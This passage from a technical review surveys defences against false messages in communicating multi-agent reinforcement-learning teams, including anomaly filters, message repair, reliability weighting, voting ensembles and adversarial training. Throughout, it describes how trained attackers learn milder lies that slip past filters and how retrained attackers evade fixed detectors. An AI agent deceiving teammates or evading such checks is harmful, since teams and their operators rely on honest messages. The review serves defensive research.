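| All honest, median instead of sum | 50.9 ± 10% | 8.5 ± 4% |
| All honest, no messages | 45.9 ± 11% | 7.6 ± 5% |
| Naive liar, no filter | 44.5 ± 10% | 5.8 ± 3% |
| Naive liar, filter | 64.9 ± 7% | 11.3 ± 3% |
| Omniscient liar, no filter | 52.6 ± 7% | 7.4 ± 3% |
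| Omniscient liar, filter | 56.5 ± 7% | 8.3 ± 3% |

When every agent was honest, the filter reduced coverage by 1.5 points, so the team kept 94% of its gain from communication. With a simpler defence, which takes the median of the messages instead of their sum, the team kept only 19%. Mitchell and colleagues put the median into a network trained to use sums, which may explain part of that loss.

The silent team may be too weak a baseline. It did little better than a scripted policy that covered 44.7% by moving at random with a preference for uncovered squares. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe training the silent team separately. If they only switched off the messages in a team that had learned to rely on them, the true gain from communication is smaller than 26 points.

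The totals include the area the liar covers for itself, so the average per honest agent is a better measure of protection. Against the naive liar, the filter nearly doubled this average, to 3.7 points above the silent team's. Against the omniscient liar, honest agents averaged only 0.7 points more than the silent team, a difference well within the spread.

The omniscient liar did less damage to an unfiltered team than the naive liar did, probably because it had learned milder lies that would pass the filter. An attacker facing an unfiltered team has no reason to make its lies milder, and could keep honest agents down to 5.8%. The filter therefore helps against a well-informed attacker mainly by limiting how extreme its lies can be.

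Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably catch every liar while barely affecting an honest team's performance, because a capable liar can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. They propose judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it. The omniscient liar they trained may not be the strongest attack, since its training penalised messages that differed greatly from the honest ones.

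### Repairing a suspicious message

Ignoring a false message doesn't recover the information an honest one would have contained. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* proposes R-MACRL, a defence that is meant to recover it. An anomaly detector network estimates the probability that a message needs repair, and the message is flagged at random with that probability. A reconstructor network then replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original, and the team combines the messages as usual.

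To train the filter, the researchers first trained an attacker that controls one member of an already trained team. The attacker changes that member's messages, but not its actions, to reduce the team's reward, and is penalized for large changes. The researchers then kept the attacker fixed and trained the filter to raise the team's reward. They gave the detector labels showing which messages were false and gave the reconstructor the original messages. They also trained the reconstructor on honest messages, which it learned to leave unchanged, so if the detector flags an honest message by mistake, reconstructing it should do less harm than deleting it.

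A network can repair an altered message only if the message still contains information about the original. If the large drone's signal always arrives reversed, a network can learn to undo the reversal. But if an attacker replaces the signal with a coin toss, R-MACRL's reconstructor can't recover the correct wing, because the message is its only input.

The attacker reduced the return of CommNet teams by 40% and 33% in two versions of a hunting game, and the filter brought the return back close to its clean value. In the traffic task, the researchers measured TarMAC's success rate, with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs:

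| Traffic task | No attack, no filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junction | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Four junctions | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

The recovery is clear at one junction, but at four junctions the intervals are too wide to establish it. The researchers don't report how filtered teams perform when every message is honest, and they don't include a no-communication baseline. The results therefore don't show how much of the communication gain the filter keeps, or whether the attacked teams still do better than teams that don't communicate.

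### Training the filter against attackers that adapt

The filter had learned to handle one fixed attacker. When the researchers froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the return in the hunting game fell by about 30% in one version and 20% in the other. In StarCraft battles, a retrained attacker also got past the filter.

They therefore treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the team loses. R-MACRL keeps a growing set of attackers and a growing set of filters, and repeats three steps:

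1. Play every attacker against every filter and record the team's average return.
2. Find a mix of attackers and a mix of filters such that neither side can gain by changing only its own mix. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the current sets.
3. Train a new attacker against the mix of filters and a new filter against the mix of attackers, then add them to the sets.

In the final defence, the team picks its filter at random. An attacker can no longer rely on a message that passes one filter, because the team may be using another.

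Across six tests with one attacker, the mix improved the team's expected return by roughly 2% to 11% compared with a single filter. In the harder hunting game, the return rose from 31.9 to 35.4. These gains are modest, and the researchers don't report how much damage a new attacker trained against the finished mix could do.

### Limiting what each message can do to a decision

In most learned systems, a network mixes all the messages together, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them affected the agent's choice. ADMAC, which Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, introduced, keeps their effects separate. Agent i gives each possible action a score:

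vᵢ = b(hᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(oᵢ, mⱼ)

b(hᵢ) contains the scores based on the agent's own history, and f(oᵢ, mⱼ) contains what message mⱼ adds to them, given the agent's current observation oᵢ. The weight wᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the message's estimated reliability. The probability of choosing action k is exp(vᵢ[k]) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions.

Suppose the small drone's own evidence gives "west" a score of 0.85 and "east" a score of 0, so it would fly west 70% of the time. A false message adds 3 to the score for "east". At a weight of 1, the drone flies west 10% of the time. At a weight of 0.2, the message adds 0.6, and the drone flies west 56% of the time. Yu and colleagues proved that raising a message's weight always raises the probability of the action whose score the message increases most, and lowers the probability of the action whose score it increases least.

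A second network, the reliability estimator, sets the weight using the message and the agent's own observations and history. For example, it can learn to give a low weight to a message that says the target is in a square the agent has already searched. In the estimator's training examples, a message is labelled reliable if it gives an above-average score to the agent's best action, meaning the one the agent would most probably choose if nobody had altered any messages. The label therefore measures whether a message is useful, so an honest message can be labelled unreliable and a false one reliable.

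Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC in three tasks with five agents each. In Food Collector, agents tell each other the coordinates of food they find. In Predator Prey, they search a grid for a stationary prey. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it has to direct the others. The attacker altered up to 30% of messages, using random noise, the most harmful of ten random messages, or one of two methods that calculate a harmful change from the team's networks.

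ADMAC performed better overall than undefended TarMAC, adversarial training without a filter, and the message ensemble. It also beat TarMAC in Predator Prey when there was no attack, though Yu and colleagues attribute this to how ADMAC combines messages, not to the estimator. They graph the time needed to finish a task with and without attacks, but they include no team without messages. They also did not train an attacker over many episodes to get past the estimator, as R-MACRL's researchers did to expose the weakness of their own filter.

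The estimator was least accurate in Treasure Hunt, where messages mattered most. Its recall there (the share of the target class that it found) was 0.79, and its precision (the share of its picks that were correct) was 0.76. Recall and precision were 0.90 and 0.86 in Food Collector, and 0.87 and 0.84 in Predator Prey. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information. They also doubt that repairing messages, as R-MACRL does, is practical, because a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know and an attacker may replace the whole message.

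### Finding faulty agents in a traffic network

A defender can try to identify which agents are faulty instead of judging each message. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tried this with simulated traffic signals that had learned to communicate. Each signal controlled one junction and learned how much to use information from each neighbour. Murimi made some signals faulty by inverting their queue readings, adding noise to the readings or fixing the signal on one phase. In a coordinated attack, several signals aimed for the same phase.

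After each run, the detector sorts each traffic signal's observations into eight types of traffic situation and records how the signal moves between combinations of situation and action. A signal stuck on one phase produces a simple, repetitive pattern. The detector also measures how far the use of each signal's communication links departs from a default level. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then repeatedly divides the signals at random according to these measures. A signal that ends up on its own after only a few divisions gets a high suspicion score.

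Murimi's main measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. When 10% of 25 signals gave inverted readings, the AUC was 0.843. When 10% of 100 signals were faulty, it was 0.982, whether the faulty signals were stuck or coordinated.

Despite these scores, the detector made many mistakes. It was given the true share of faulty signals and flagged that many. In the two tests with 100 signals, about 2 of the 10 flagged signals were honest, and the detector missed a similar number of faulty ones. In the test with 25 signals, about half of the flagged signals were honest. An operator would not normally know the number of faulty signals, and if every signal were honest, a rule that flags the top 10% would produce only false alarms. AUC can't measure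 this problem because it is undefined when no signals are faulty.

The results also come from the conditions that suited the detector best. The version that scored 0.843 averaged 0.510, about chance, across all tests with 25 signals. The version that scored 0.982 averaged 0.727 with 100 signals and 0.581 with 25. On the three attacks for which Murimi reports both methods with 25 signals, a simple check of whether messages were consistent averaged 0.632, and the second version averaged 0.612.

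Finding a faulty agent doesn't restore the team's performance. A stuck signal still holds up traffic after its neighbours stop using its messages, and they lose any accurate information it was sending. Murimi tried cutting the communication links to flagged signals, but this didn't meet the preset success criteria across all conditions, and it made traffic significantly worse in one test with noisy readings. Murimi treats these trials as preliminary and bases no main claim on them. The main results include detection scores but not returns with or without an attack, and there is no baseline for signals trained without communication.

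### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm makes an agent discount an honest message and lose the information in it. In the two-door example, the agent has one scout that always knows the correct door and its own sensor that is right 70% of the time. Suppose a detector flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest reports, and the agent uses its sensor whenever a report is flagged. It then succeeds 98.5% of the time with an honest scout and 63% of the time with one that always lies. Without the detector, these figures would be 100% and 0%, so the detector seems to greatly reduce the harm from lies while only slightly lowering success with an honest scout.

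However, the detector lowers the agent's success rate when lies are rare. When 1% of reports are false, about 85% of the reports the detector flags are honest, and the agent succeeds 98.1% of the time with the detector and 99% without it. The detector improves the average result only if more than about 2.3% of reports are false. If the scout learns which lies the detector misses, the detector no longer protects the agent but still flags honest reports.

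A detector's false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across messages. A detector that looks for unusual messages is most likely to flag rare ones, and some rare messages are vital. Suppose a floor is about to collapse on one flight in 1,000, and honest drones send a warning only then. If 1% of drones are deceptive and send the same warning on half of their flights, only about 17% of warnings are true, so a filter that weights messages by their probability of being true would nearly ignore them.

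The receiver should still take the warning seriously if the stakes are high enough. If the penalty is 100 for flying into a collapse and 1 for a needless detour, ignoring the warning has an expected penalty of about 17, while heeding it has a penalty of at most 1. A message's influence should therefore depend on the stakes as well as the probability that it is true. In ADMAC, a message with a low weight can still determine the agent's action if it adds a large enough score to that action, but the estimator's training treats a wrong label as equally serious whether the message is a routine report or an emergency warning.

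In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) use almost the opposite rule to an anomaly filter. They give more weight to reports that differ from the receiver's own observations, arguing that these reports carry more new information. If two reports have similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.1 with the receiver's own view, the formula gives them relative weights of about 31% and 69%. This helps an agent learn about things it can't see, but a liar could exploit it by sending an unusual report.

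The Gaussian-process filter partly avoids this conflict because it allows for differences between what agents see in different places. It treats a report as suspicious only if it disagrees with reports from nearby agents that should have seen something similar. But an honest drone that is first to see a small fire may also disagree with its neighbours. The filter cannot request a second look, which might resolve the disagreement but would take some time.

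### Where examples of attacks come from

Training R-MACRL's detector requires messages labelled true or false, and training its reconstructor requires the original of each altered message. Both are easy to get in a simulation because the researchers make the alterations. A deployed team has no such labels. Its operators may discover after an accident that one message was false, but they can't tell from a poor return alone which message caused it, and they may not notice a successful lie.

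ADMAC also generated its own training examples, about 300,000 in total, by running a trained team in simulation and replacing at least half of the messages with random numbers or with harmful messages calculated from the team's networks. Labeling these examples requires knowing what the agent would have done with unaltered messages, which is again easy in simulation but hard after a real attack.

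Developers of language-model teams face the same shortage. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) describes attack data as scarce and trains each agent's detector on debates generated to imitate different threats. Generated attacks are far better than none, since designers can produce as many as they want and include some that nobody has seen yet. But generated attacks can't show how often real attackers would use each method, so a detector's threshold may still be badly wrong for the team that uses it.

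The Gaussian-process filter and BARD-MARL don't need labelled examples of attacks, but they still need information about what is normal and how many agents may be faulty. Mitchell and colleagues trained their model on honest observations. In the picture task, they set the filter's sensitivity so that honest agents received an average weight of 0.9. Operators could collect such data from ordinary runs if nobody was already sending false messages. They would also have to collect it again when the environment changed, because honest reports from an unfamiliar place could otherwise look false.

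## Can voting over messages guarantee a safe decision?

A detector can flag false messages only if it has learned what false or honest messages look like. An agent that takes a vote over its messages doesn't need to identify the false ones, as long as there aren't too many. Sun and colleagues used this idea to build a defence called the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), where "ablated" means that the agent leaves some messages out. Under certain conditions, AME guarantees that honest messages support the agent's decision, whatever the false messages contain.

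### How the vote works

Before training, the designer chooses a number k. During training, every message is honest, and at each step the agent acts on its own observations and k messages drawn at random, so it learns to manage with only some of the messages. This training needs no examples of attacks and works with any learning algorithm.

After training, the agent applies the policy to every set of k messages. With eight incoming messages and k = 2, there are 28 pairs, so the policy produces 28 proposed actions. If the actions are discrete, such as "east" and "west", the agent takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of the proposals for each coordinate. Only one network has to be trained, but each decision takes more computation. For example, an agent in a team of ten has to run the network 36 times per step when k = 2.

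With k = 1, AME resembles the majority vote among scouts, except that each vote also depends on the agent's own observations. A larger k lets the agent combine reports. For example, one drone may report that the survivor is in the west wing and another that the west door is blocked. The agent needs a subset with both reports to choose the right plan.

### Why a winning action has honest support

A false message can affect only the subsets that contain it. Suppose the agent receives n messages, of which c are false, and write (n choose k) for the number of subsets of size k. Then (n − c choose k) subsets are clean, meaning that they contain no false message. For discrete actions, the guarantee holds if

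votes for the winning action > (n choose k) − (n − c choose k)

The right-hand side is the number of subsets with at least one false message. With eight messages, two liars and k = 2, 15 of the 28 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one false message, so the winning action needs at least 14 votes. The liars can control at most 13 votes, so at least one vote for the winning action must come from a pair of honest messages. The winning action is therefore one that the trained policy would have chosen on honest information.

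The agent can check this condition at every step by counting votes, but the check depends on the assumed number of liars. If there are three liars instead of two, 18 pairs contain a false message, so a harmful action could get 18 votes. An agent that requires 14 would then wrongly treat the action as safe.

For continuous actions, the condition is

(n − c choose k) > ½ (n choose k)

so that more than half of the subsets are clean. The median of a list always lies between the lowest and highest values of any majority of the list. If three of five proposed speeds are 40, 45 and 50, the median is between 40 and 50 whatever the other two are. When clean subsets are in the majority, each coordinate of the agent's action therefore lies within the range that honest messages suggest.

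An action supported by honest messages can still be wrong. Suppose that, with two liars and k = 2, 13 of the 15 clean pairs lead the policy to vote for "west", which is correct, and the other two lead it to vote for "east". If the liars add their 13 votes to "east", it wins by 15 to 13 and meets the condition. One honest sender with a fogged lens could be enough to cause this, because its report appears in five of the clean pairs and the policy needs to go wrong on only two of them.

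The median can also be a bad compromise. Suppose a drone has to pass a pillar, and eight clean pairs suggest steering left (−1) while seven suggest steering right (+1). If the 13 affected pairs all suggest 0, the median is 0 and the drone flies into the pillar. The guarantee still holds, because 0 lies between −1 and +1. Sun and colleagues argue that actions within the honest range are relatively safe in many practical problems, such as driving at 45 mph when honest messages suggest 40 or 50. They acknowledge that this can fail in extreme cases.

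### More information per decision, less protection

The table applies the continuous-action condition to a team of nine agents, each of which receives eight messages. The last column gives the number of senders that must know a fact before more than half of the subsets include a report of it. Setting k = 8 gives the ordinary undefended policy.

| k | Subsets | Clean with one liar | Clean with two liars | Clean with three liars | Liars tolerated | Senders that must know a fact |
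|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 | None | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 1 |

An agent that considers more messages at a time can use more information in each vote, but each liar then affects a larger share of the votes. With k = 4, a single liar appears in exactly half of the subsets, which is already too many.

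With a small k, voting protects information that many agents share but can discard information that only one agent has, even when nobody lies. If k = 2 and only one sender has seen the survivor, just seven of the 28 pairs include its report. In the other 21, the policy proposes whatever it would have done without the report, so the witness can be outvoted. If there are also two liars who vote together, five of the six honest senders would have to know the fact to be sure of outvoting them.

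A larger team eases the trade-off only if the number of liars grows more slowly than the team. When a fraction p of the messages is false, the share of clean subsets of k messages is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, and it has to stay above one half. If a fifth of the messages are false, each vote can rest on at most three messages, whether the team has 20 members or 2,000, because 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41.

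### From single decisions to the return

Sun and colleagues extend the guarantee from single decisions to the whole return. If actions are discrete and both conditions hold at every step, each action the agent takes is one that the trained policy could have chosen after drawing some honest subset. Any run under attack is therefore a possible run without an attack, though perhaps one with unlucky draws, so the return under attack cannot be lower than the lowest return the trained policy can get with honest messages.

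That lowest return may be very low. The small drone earns either 1 or 0, so if its policy ever fails on honest messages, the theorem guarantees only a return of 0. An attack could reduce its average return from 0.9 to 0.2 without contradicting the theorem. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the lowest return from runs without an attack. This estimate tends to be too high, because a limited number of runs often misses the true worst case.

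For continuous actions, the theorem compares the expected attacked return with the subset policy's expected clean return:

attacked return ≥ clean return − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest absolute expected return of any policy. ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the honest range. ε_P is the largest difference between two such actions in their next-state probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states.

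Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_max takes its highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), and ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 10 and the theorem limits the loss to 1. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return and the limit on the loss are both 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If each acceleration leads deterministically to a different next position, ε_P reaches its maximum of 2, and the theorem guarantees nothing at any commonly used discount factor. The guarantee is much stronger for single decisions than for returns, so the support for using AME over a whole task comes mainly from experiments.

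### Three tasks under attack

In FoodCollector, nine agents each look for food of their own colour while avoiding poison. An agent loses 0.5 reward for every step it still has food to find, and 1 for touching poison. The agents' sensors have a short range, so they help each other by following a fixed rule. When an agent sees food of another agent's colour, it sends that agent its own position and the distance to the food. The receiver keeps the latest message from every sender, so it can hold several reports about the same food.

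In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products and lose reward when their stock doesn't match demand. At each step, 300 buyers each ask a randomly chosen distributor for a product, so each distributor sees about 30 requests. The distributors then tell each other what buyers requested. All requests come from the same underlying demand, so every honest report is a sample of it. This is an ideal case for voting because no distributor holds a fact that the others lack.

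The third task tests learned messages. Nine agents each see a small patch of a handwritten digit, move around the image for five steps and exchange messages. They then average their predictions to name the digit.

Sun and colleagues used k = 2 throughout, which guarantees protection against two liars in teams of nine or ten. Some attackers sent random messages. In InventoryManager, others rearranged the demand figures, for example by reporting the most popular product as the least popular. Adaptive attackers learned by trial and error which messages most reduced one victim's reward. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

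In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, agents without a defence lost much of their return under attack. Against strong adaptive attackers, they sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Agents with AME had similar returns whether there were no liars, one or two. They still did better than undefended agents with three liars in a team of nine, where only ten of the 28 pairs of messages are free of lies. AME also kept the digit classifiers accurate under attack, so its benefit extends to messages without a fixed meaning.

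The guarantee assumes that every affected subset votes for the same harmful action, but real attackers may not achieve this. In the digit task, AME did well even when six of the eight messages each agent received were random. Only one of the 28 possible pairs of messages was clean, so an honest majority can't explain the result. But random messages don't push the votes towards any particular wrong action, and the undefended classifier also coped moderately well when only a few messages were random. The test is therefore weak evidence of how AME would handle six attackers working together.

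The adaptive attackers were stronger, but not necessarily the strongest possible. Sun and colleagues treat them as a worst case because the most harmful attack is, in theory, the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem, but a learning algorithm may not find that solution. Each attacker also chose its message based on its own observation, which makes it harder for several attackers to coordinate their votes.

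In both main tasks, the agents' actions do not affect one another, and Sun and colleagues measured only the victim's reward. The experiments therefore do not cover cases where a misled agent obstructs its teammates, as when a car drives into an occupied junction.

### What the vote costs when everyone is honest

Sun and colleagues trained agents without messages for both main tasks, a baseline that many studies of defences omit. Communication raised the return in both tasks, and they report that agents with AME still made good use of honest messages. They graph the returns without giving exact values, so readers can't calculate precisely what share of the gain from communication AME keeps.

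Sun and colleagues also varied k in both tasks. A larger k gave a higher return when every message was honest, as the table of subsets would suggest, but left agents more exposed to attack. They consider k = 2 a good balance. Larger values violate the continuous-action condition for two liars, but agents that used them still resisted attacks better than undefended agents. A designer who expects weak attacks might reasonably give up the guarantee for a higher return when messages are honest.

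This drawback should be greater in a small team. With five agents, each receives four messages, and one liar appears in exactly half of the pairs. Only k = 1 then meets the continuous-action condition, so the agent can never combine two messages in a single vote. This may partly explain why AME did worse overall than ADMAC in Yu and colleagues' tests, which used teams of five and included a task in which only one agent knows where each treasure is.

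### Training against attackers did not match it

Sun and colleagues compared AME with adversarial training, in which an agent practises against an attacker that is also learning. In FoodCollector with two false senders, they trained the attacker and the agent in turn, switching every 200 rounds. The resulting agents were no more robust than agents trained only on honest messages, and under strong adaptive attacks they too sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated.

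An agent can always match a non-communicating agent by ignoring the messages it receives, so this training failed to produce even that simple policy. Sun and colleagues suggest this happened because the team was large, the agent didn't know which senders were false, and false messages could differ greatly from honest ones. They also shuffled the messages in FoodCollector so that the agent would treat all senders alike. Shuffling sped up learning, but it prevented the agent from learning to distrust a particular position in the list. The comparison is evidence against this training procedure, but a different one might do better.

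AME avoids the problem because it only limits how many votes each message can affect, which doesn't require learning what an attacker will do.

### Checking fewer subsets

In a large team, an agent may not have time to check every subset of messages. AME can use a random selection of subsets instead, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. With eight messages, two liars and k = 2, a random pair is clean, meaning it has no message from a liar, 54% of the time. If the agent takes the median over five random pairs, most of those pairs are clean about 57% of the time.

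These probabilities apply to one step, and a FoodCollector run can last 200 steps. The chance that the guarantee holds at every step of a run that long is practically zero. Sun and colleagues criticise an earlier voting defence for image classifiers because its guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions.

Even so, FoodCollector agents that checked a single pair per step earned much more under attack than undefended agents. With only one pair there is no vote, so part of AME's benefit must come from elsewhere. An agent that considers two messages at a time often sees no false ones, and it has been trained to act on little information. The vote's own contribution is the difference between checking one pair and checking all 28. Sun and colleagues found that the return under attack fell as agents checked fewer pairs, so the vote does help.

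### Removing suspects before the vote

If an agent could remove some liars first, it could safely use a larger k. Sun and colleagues tested a way to find the liars. The agent works out which action it would take after hearing each sender alone, and measures how far that action is from the median. Over 20 runs with two hijacked and six honest senders, the hijacked senders' messages led to actions further from the median on average.

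In a team of 30 with three liars, the continuous-action condition limits the subset size k to at most 5. If the agent removes one liar, two remain among 28 messages and k can rise to 8. But if it removes an honest sender by mistake, three liars remain among the 28 messages. Only 35% of subsets of eight then contain no liar's message, so the guarantee no longer holds. Like other anomaly detectors, the method may flag an honest sender that has unique information.

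### Guarantees against other kinds of attack

AME assumes that only a limited number of messages are false, but it allows those messages to be changed in any way. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues that this assumption restricts such defences in complex situations. It proposes CroMAC, which trains agents so that their performance has a guaranteed lower bound when messages are perturbed. A defence that allows every message to be changed has to limit the changes in some other way, because if an attacker could replace every message with anything, the messages couldn't guarantee better performance than the agent could achieve alone.

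Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use random noise to calculate how large a change an agent's decision can withstand. Each calculation is a statistical test with a small chance α of being wrong. They point out that with N agents, the chance that at least one test is wrong can be as high as Nα. If α is 5%, that limit is 20% for four agents, and lowering it to 5% requires an error rate of 1.25% per test. The full version of AME has no such chance of error when its conditions hold, but it protects only against a limited number of liars. Mu and colleagues also search over the agents' possible changes of action to find a lower bound on the team's reward, since some changes do the team no harm. They tested the method on teams of two and four agents. In a team of two, each agent receives only one message, so AME could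 not tolerate even one liar.

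## Does training against attackers protect a team without weakening it?

Voting works poorly in small teams and in teams whose members each know something different. Another option is to let agents practise against false messages. In adversarial training, designers train two sides in turn. They first hold the team's policy fixed while an attacker learns which false messages lower the team's return most. They then hold the attacker fixed while the team learns to raise its return despite those messages. Repeating the two steps is meant to approach

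max over π of the min over ν of J(π, ν)

where J(π, ν) is the return of a team with policy π against an attacker with policy ν.

Earlier attempts to train agents against attackers had mixed results. In the FoodCollector task, Sun and colleagues found that this training made agents no more robust than training on honest messages alone. Blumenkamp and Prorok retrained honest agents against a liar, and the agents recovered most of their losses, but the liar's policy no longer changed.

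### Two ways the training can fail

The team may learn to beat only the attacker it has met. Suppose the agent at the two doors trains with a scout that always lies. It learns to take the door the scout did not name, and succeeds 100% of the time with this scout but 0% with an honest one. If the attacker retrains, its best response is to tell the truth, and the agent has to learn to follow reports again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, even though the agent ends each round with a perfect score against the latest attacker.

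Keeping old attackers in the training pool breaks the circle, but if half the scouts in the pool lie, the agent learns to ignore them all. It then succeeds 70% of the time whatever the scout does, so it would score as perfectly robust on a test that measures only how far success falls under attack.

The robust agent succeeds 70% of the time, the same as an agent trained without messages, so it has kept none of the gain from communication. Its margin over that baseline under attack is also zero, so removing the communication channel would have given the same protection.

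Adding more honest scouts to the pool doesn't solve this. Once fewer than 30% of reports are false, the agent does best to follow all of them, so it has no protection when a liar appears. Adversarial training can do better only if something helps the agent tell an attack from honest messages, or if the altered messages still contain useful information.

### A varied population of attackers

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MA3C, a method that addresses the first failure by training a team against many different attackers. It also lets each attacker alter every message in the team.

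A team of N agents has N(N − 1) channels, or 90 in a team of ten, so a single network choosing changes for all of them at once would have to search a very large set of options. MA3C therefore builds each attacker from N cooperating parts. Part i receives the same observations as agent i and alters the N − 1 messages that agent i sends, or nine in a team of ten. The parts share one reward, the negative of the team's reward. They can send different false versions of a report to different receivers.

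MA3C keeps a population of 20 such attackers. It compares two attackers by how the team behaves under each. A network compresses ten recorded runs per attacker into a list of numbers, and MA3C measures the distance between the lists. In each round, it trains a randomly chosen quarter of the population further. If a newly trained attacker is far enough from its nearest neighbour in the population, MA3C adds it and removes the oldest attacker. Otherwise, it keeps only the more damaging of the two. Meanwhile, the team trains against attackers drawn at random from the population.

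In a StarCraft battle, one attacker learned to send two fighters to a false enemy position, and another made the fighters stay inactive.

Yuan and colleagues consider robustness against unlimited changes almost impossible, so they limit how much the attackers can change each message. The limit also gives the team less reason to ignore messages, because a slightly altered message is still informative.

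They tested the method on four kinds of task. In the traffic task, MA3C made TarMAC teams more robust than the other training methods did. The main results cover the other three. In Hallway, agents start at random places in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same moment. In the StarCraft battles, a scout finds the enemy and its teammates must get there and win. In Gold Panner, three agents start in different regions and must pick up the gold together, but only one of them can see it. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with honest messages and then under attack, averaged over five training runs. The attacked figures are also averaged over 20 attackers that the teams had not met in training.

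| Task | Trained on honest messages | Trained with random noise | Trained against one evolving attacker | MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 100 / 9 | 100 / 61 | 52 / 63 | 94 / 91 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 100 / 0 | 99 / 13 | 67 / 88 | 97 / 98 |
| StarCraft, two fighters | 81 / 26 | 88 / 51 | 84 / 28 | 86 / 67 |
| StarCraft, ten fighters | 63 / 57 | 60 / 54 | 57 / 61 | 62 / 62 |
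| Gold Panner, four regions | 88 / 38 | 88 / 41 | 86 / 81 | 87 / 81 |
| Gold Panner, nine regions | 82 / 30 | 85 / 48 | 82 / 76 | 82 / 76 |

A team can closely fit the attacks it trains on. In the three-corridor Hallway, teams trained with random noise succeeded 100% of the time against random noise but 13% against learned attackers. Teams trained against one evolving attacker had trouble even with honest messages. Their success rates in Hallway without an attack had standard deviations of 47 and 48 points, which suggests that some training runs worked and others failed almost completely. On average these teams did better under attack than without it, which would be expected if they had fitted their attacker, but the spread is too wide to be sure. They had these problems even though their training pool included the attacker's earlier versions.

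MA3C avoided most of this. It lowered clean success by 6 and 3 points in the two Hallway tasks and by at most 1 point elsewhere, and it greatly raised success under attack in five of the six tasks. Training against a varied population of attackers helped in some tasks. Without the rule that favours unusual attackers, success under attack fell from 67% to 54% in the two-fighter battle and from 81% to 68% in the smaller Gold Panner. But in both Gold Panner tasks, training against one evolving attacker worked just as well as MA3C. MA3C teams also overfitted somewhat to the attackers they trained against. In the three-corridor Hallway, they succeeded 98% of the time against learned attackers but only 79 ± 18% against random noise.

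The test probably makes MA3C look better than it is, because Yuan and colleagues used MA3C's own technique to create the test attackers. They also took these attackers from five stages of training, so some were probably weak, and the average result against 20 attackers can look good even if one of them nearly always wins. When they let attackers change messages more than the teams had experienced in training, every method did worse, though MA3C still had the highest win rate in the two-fighter battle.

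Their results also lack a no-communication baseline. In the two-corridor Hallway, MA3C kept 94% of the gain from communication if a silent team would always fail, but 88% if a silent team would succeed half the time. The baseline matters most in the ten-fighter battle, where even undefended teams lost only 6 points under attack. The attacks may have been weak there, or the fighters may have hardly used their messages.

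The message ensemble, AME, did badly in several of these tasks. In the smaller Gold Panner, its success rate was 23% with honest messages and 10% under attack. The tasks suit it poorly because five of the six involve only two or three agents, so each agent receives one or two messages, too few to outvote even one false message. In Gold Panner, leaving out the message from the agent that sees the gold also removes the one report that matters. AME did better in the two-fighter battle when the attackers could reach only some of the channels, with 81% on honest messages and 60% under attack, but MA3C still reached 86% and 81%.

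MA3C needs more training time and graphics memory than simpler methods because it trains a population of attackers along with the team. Once training ends, the team runs a single policy, so each decision takes no extra computation, unlike with a vote over many subsets.

### Spreading a team's reliance

Teams often depend heavily on a few channels, as the customer-service agents in MESA did. DMAC, a 2025 method, is meant to reduce this dependence. It trains an adversary to find and mask (block) the channels the team depends on most. It then retrains the team under this masking, so that agents learn to get what they need through other channels.

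Suppose three scouts can all see the doors, but the agent has learned to listen only to the first. When the adversary masks the first scout's messages, the agent has to learn to use the other two. If the first scout later lies, the agent can weigh the lie against two honest reports. If only the first scout can see the doors, masking its messages gives the agent practice in using its own sensor, but doesn't give it another source for what the scout saw.

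A missing message is also easier to handle than a false one, because an agent can tell when a channel is silent and switch to another source, but has no similar cue that a report is false. Training with masked channels therefore protects directly against lost messages, but it protects against lies only to the extent that the agent learns to weigh several reports together.

### Sending fewer messages

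Some systems learn to communicate only when it pays. IC3Net's gate does this by blocking a message or letting it through. NDQ, which Yuan and colleagues used in one of their tests, shortens the messages themselves. Put simply, its training favours messages with a high value of

I(A; M) − β H(M)

Here I(A; M) measures how much the message M reveals about an agent's action A. H(M) is the message's entropy, or average information content, and β sets how strongly the system penalises longer or more varied messages. If the large drone reports both which wing the survivor is in and the colour of the roof, training removes the colour because only the wing affects what the small drone does.

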